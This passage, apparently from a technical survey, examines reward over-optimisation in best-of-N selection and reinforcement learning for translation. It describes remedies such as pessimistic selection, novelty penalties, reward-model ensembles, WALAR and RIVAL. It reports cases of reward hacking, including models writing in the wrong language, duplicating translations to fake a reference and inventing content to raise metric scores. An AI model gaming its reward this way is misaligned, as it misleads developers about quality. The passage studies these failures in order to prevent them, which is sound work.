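Khattar and colleagues describe the benefit as modest, and even that may overstate it. Each percentage has a standard error of up to two points, and the last column shows the best result from four values of λ, with a different value chosen for each simulator error. Best-of-75 with an error-free simulator reached only 49.8%, less than soft selection reached with two of the faulty simulators. Either chance contributed to this result, or the scoring rule, which looks only five control steps ahead, is itself a poor proxy.

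Another test allowed only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe movements chosen still rose from 95 to 161 as N rose from 5 to 75. The simulator had wrongly predicted that these movements were safe, so no rule that uses only its predictions can remove them.

### A limit that doesn't grow with N

Under best-of-N, the limit on how much more likely an output can become rises with N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a rule called inference-time pessimism, which keeps this limit fixed. It aims to return each output with probability

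q(Y) = p(Y) · max(0, (P(Y) − τ) / β)

Here p(Y) is the generator's probability, β sets how cautious the rule is, and the threshold τ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The rule never returns outputs that score below τ. Above τ, the weight grows linearly with the score, whereas in soft best-of-N it grows exponentially. If no score exceeds P_max, no output can become more than M = (P_max − τ)/β times as likely as it is under the generator, whatever N is.

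The procedure has three steps:

1. Generate N candidates and find the τ at which their weights, max(0, (P(Y) − τ)/β), average 1.
2. Generate new candidates one by one, and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by M.
3. Return the first accepted candidate. If N candidates have failed, return one more without checking it.

In the example with percentile scores, β = 0.125 gives τ = 0.5 and M = 4. The expected true reward is then 0.65, a little better than best-of-4. Both rules have a 19% chance of returning a worthless output, but the pessimistic rule never returns anything from the bottom half of the ranking. A poor choice of β can still give a much worse result, such as an expected true reward of 0.23 with β = 0.005.

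The formula for q(Y) comes from maximising the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = ½ · Σ p(Y) · (q(Y)/p(Y) − 1)²

This penalty limits the metric's errors on the returned outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of those errors is at most √(1 + 2χ²) · ε, where ε is the root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs. A small KL divergence does not guarantee a similar limit, as the example with heavy-tailed errors showed.

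The guarantee compares the rule with any better system. Let C be the average, over that system's outputs, of the ratio of each output's probability under the system to its probability under the generator. With β = ε/√C and enough candidates, the rule's true reward is at most a constant times ε·√C below the better system's. No method can guarantee a smaller gap, except by improving the constant. Reducing the metric's error by a factor of 1,000 shrinks this bound by a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of 100 for the best-of-N bound.

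However, the pessimistic rule needs more candidates and a β that depends on two quantities developers rarely know. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic rule's levelled off. But in *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call the rule, which Block helped develop, too conservative, and note that it seldom beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

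### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Their own method, caution, brings in information that the score doesn't contain. It returns the candidate with the highest

P(Y) − λ · ‖f(Y) − h(Y)‖²

The vector h(Y) is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and f(Y) is a small network's prediction of it. Yu and colleagues train the small network on ordinary answers from the generator, so its predictions are accurate for familiar answers and inaccurate for unusual ones. Training needs prompts but no labels, and the penalty takes about as much computation as the reward.

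They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it there and on two harder sets. Each cell gives accuracy at the best N and then at N = 512:

| Test | Reward model | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

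Cautious selection prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the harder sets, the best method was to return the most familiar answer without using the reward model, so adding a penalty did not make up for a bad reward model.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it down to 996th, apparently because the answer lacked the required line with the final number. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was 1.7%, which is worse than guessing, since many of the questions are multiple-choice. This also suggests that many of the chosen answers were in a form the checker couldn't read.

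A small network that predicted the vectors more accurately did worse, because it also predicted them well for unusual answers. In translation, the penalty might penalise nonsense, but it could also penalise a good translation of an unusual sentence.

### Why ensembles help, and when they don't

Averaging several reward models should cancel errors that they don't share. Coste and colleagues (2023) argued from experiments with simulated labels that such ensembles effectively prevent over-optimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic.

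They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, all almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, so they also shared more mistakes.

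Such models need a common baseline before their rewards can be combined. Training on preferences fixes only the difference between two answers' rewards, so one model may score every answer to a prompt five points higher than another does. A median or minimum across models would then be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that keeps the rewards for each pair of answers centred on zero.

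For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N with a single large reward model beat the original system's output in 85.3% of comparisons. An ensemble of five reward models that were fine-tuned separately raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five that were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, but PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data, also preferred the ensembles. Averaging the models' rewards worked about as well as subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. The better kind of ensemble takes a lot of compute because it requires pretraining five models.

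With reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues found five exploits that every member of an ensemble rewarded:

- About half of a chat assistant's answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied twice as much text from the original post.
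- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which removes a common source of errors.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. If each model's error is b + e, where b is the same for every model and e is independent across models, averaging K models divides the variance of e by K and leaves b unchanged. In the earlier example with normal errors, picking the best of ten candidates gained 1.09 with one metric. With five fully independent metrics it would gain 1.40. If half of the error variance is shared, five metrics would gain 1.22, and even infinitely many would gain only 1.26. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't help with b either, because b is the same in every model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the optimised system approaches one optimised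 for the average reward, including any shared bias.

Five copies of BLEURT would therefore probably all have given the hotel reviews high scores. Yan and colleagues' mixture of BLEURT and COMET, and the rank-averaged ensemble of translation metrics, worked because the metrics they combined differed in more than their random seeds.

### WALAR: adding checks for known faults

When all the available metrics share a fault, developers need a different type of check. *Mending the Holes* describes WALAR, which trains translation models by reinforcement learning on source text alone, without any human translations. Its main reward is MetricX-24, used without a reference, which scores translations from −25 to 0. Training on this score alone led models to exploit several faults:

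- **Wrong language.** LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model, ended up writing 92% of its translations in the wrong language. A Korean translation of a sentence that should have been in Chinese scored −2.36.
- **No translation.** A rewording of an English sentence in English scored −3.08.
- **A self-made reference.** A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also work with references, and it treated the second copy as one. Larger models didn't do this.
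- **Added or missing content.** A translation with an invented clause at the end scored −2.05.

The repaired reward is −25 if a language identifier finds the wrong language. Otherwise it is

MetricX score + 20 · F, with F = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A multilingual embedding model matches words in the translation with words in the source. Precision is the share of the translation's words that have a match, and recall is the share of the source's words that do. If a source has ten words and a translation has twelve, with nine matched pairs, F is 0.82. Adding six invented words to the translation would lower F to 0.64 and reduce the reward by 3.5 points.

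These are the results for LLaMAX3-8B over 1,414 language directions. The last column is spBLEU, a version of BLEU that works on fragments of words:

| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 |

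Human translations averaged 62 tokens. XCOMET-XL scored the system without word matching slightly higher than the one with it, at 71.9 compared with 71.3, even though the system without it had a lower spBLEU than the untrained model. Developers who relied on this learned metric to choose between the two systems would have kept the one that adds content.

The word matching used in the repair gives high scores to words copied from the source. This led to translations in mixed languages, so the researchers added a tool that detects and removes such passages before scoring. The results also depend on the weight, as raising it from 20 to 25 made all three automatic scores worse.

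Human raters confirmed the improvement in two language pairs. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred WALAR's translation in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The two other models tested improved less, by 0.5 and 1.0 spBLEU points. Much of the benefit didn't depend on reinforcement learning. LLaMAX's spBLEU rose to 18.8 with ordinary supervised training on the translation with the highest repaired reward among 32 samples for each sentence.

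### RIVAL: retraining the reward model

WALAR's checks cover only faults that somebody has noticed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, instead update the reward model as the translator changes. For Chinese–English video subtitles, they trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward model was right 99.5% of the time.

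The smaller model still exploited the reward model. During reinforcement learning the reward kept rising, but the model began adding content that wasn't in the source. When GPT-4o judged the translations against its own, the gap shrank and then widened again. The reward model had only been given weak translations from the original Qwen model, so its accuracy on those was little evidence of how well it could score the new ones.

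RIVAL therefore alternates between updating the reward model and training the translator against it. In each update, the reward model learns to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the translator's current ones and some of its older ones. According to Gao and colleagues' formula for fresh labels, such rounds should help. The average rating from GPT-4o rose from 3.13 before training to 3.68 after the second round, but fell to 3.53 after the third, while the CometKiwi score continued to rise. GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the translator was meant to imitate, so its ratings may favour similar wording.

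To steady the process on news translation, Li and colleagues trained the reward model to predict BLEU as well. For Chinese–English, Qwen2.5-7B began at 25.6 BLEU and 68.6 on CometKiwi:

| Reward | Round 1: BLEU / CometKiwi | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 28.3 / 69.9 | 27.7 / 71.2 | 26.7 / 73.3 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU | 29.5 / 70.2 | 32.9 / 72.4 | 33.4 / 73.6 |

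Both scores improved with the BLEU prediction but diverged after the first round without it, much as they did when Yan and colleagues trained on learned metrics. English–German, which was not part of the training, fell from 27.2 BLEU to 25.3 with the prediction and 24.0 without it. The method is also resource-intensive, because each round retrains a reward model ten times the size of the translator and needs translations from a stronger system.

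### Mixing two unlike rewards

An approach that needs less compute is to combine two different rewards from the start. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* averages CometKiwi with LaBSE, which measures how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are, to penalise fluent translations whose meaning differs from the source. The two scores had a correlation of 0.53 over 5,060 translations, so they are related but far from redundant.

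The researchers trained NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, with GRPO on English source text. Its chrF++ score improved in all 13 target languages, most in Traditional Chinese (5.0 points). However, they did not train a system on either reward alone, so the results can't show how much combining the two contributed.

In a blind test with 50 sentence pairs per language, raters preferred the trained system for Traditional Chinese by 68% to 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where chrF++ had risen by two points or less, raters' preferences were indistinguishable from chance. A test of that size would miss most moderate improvements, so the results for these three languages are weak evidence for or against an improvement.

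The mixture did not prevent a collapse in Tibetan. The best version gained 3.0 points in the main experiment, but in a longer run of 10,000 steps the score fell below 2. All the candidates for a sentence had ended up with nearly the same reward, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With the researchers' formula, rewards of 0.7001 and 0.6999 give advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, while rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 1 and −1. A difference a thousand times smaller therefore has half the effect on training, even if it is pure noise. Early stopping on held-out sentences avoided the collapse. Changing the KL penalty made little difference to the scores in Basque and Traditional Chinese, the two languages in which the researchers tested it.

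### Symptoms, causes and first remedies

Several causes can act at once, so the table gives only a starting point for each symptom.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The top candidate's reward swings during training | The max-margin loss pushes down good leaders while the best-reward candidate still ranks low, or ties make the target arbitrary | Switch to the contrastive-margin loss, and break ties in favour of the higher model score |
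| Good outputs become less probable while their ranking improves | The loss depends only on the gap between two similar outputs | Check which outputs gain probability. If they are worse, use a loss that stops at a finite gap and add likelihood training on trusted outputs |
| The same output appears for many inputs | The metric overrates a universal output, or nearly equal rewards have turned noise into large updates | Return to an earlier version, then mix in the token-level loss or a metric with different faults. Skip groups with almost no spread in reward |
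| The score rises but human ratings stay flat | Training exploits faults that the checking metrics share, or the human test is too small | Read the outputs whose scores rose most and add a direct check for the fault. If there is none, rate more segments |
| Quality falls as N grows | The metric overrates some of the outputs it scores highest | Rate a sample of the highest-scoring candidates and cap N. Try soft or pessimistic selection if a larger N is necessary |
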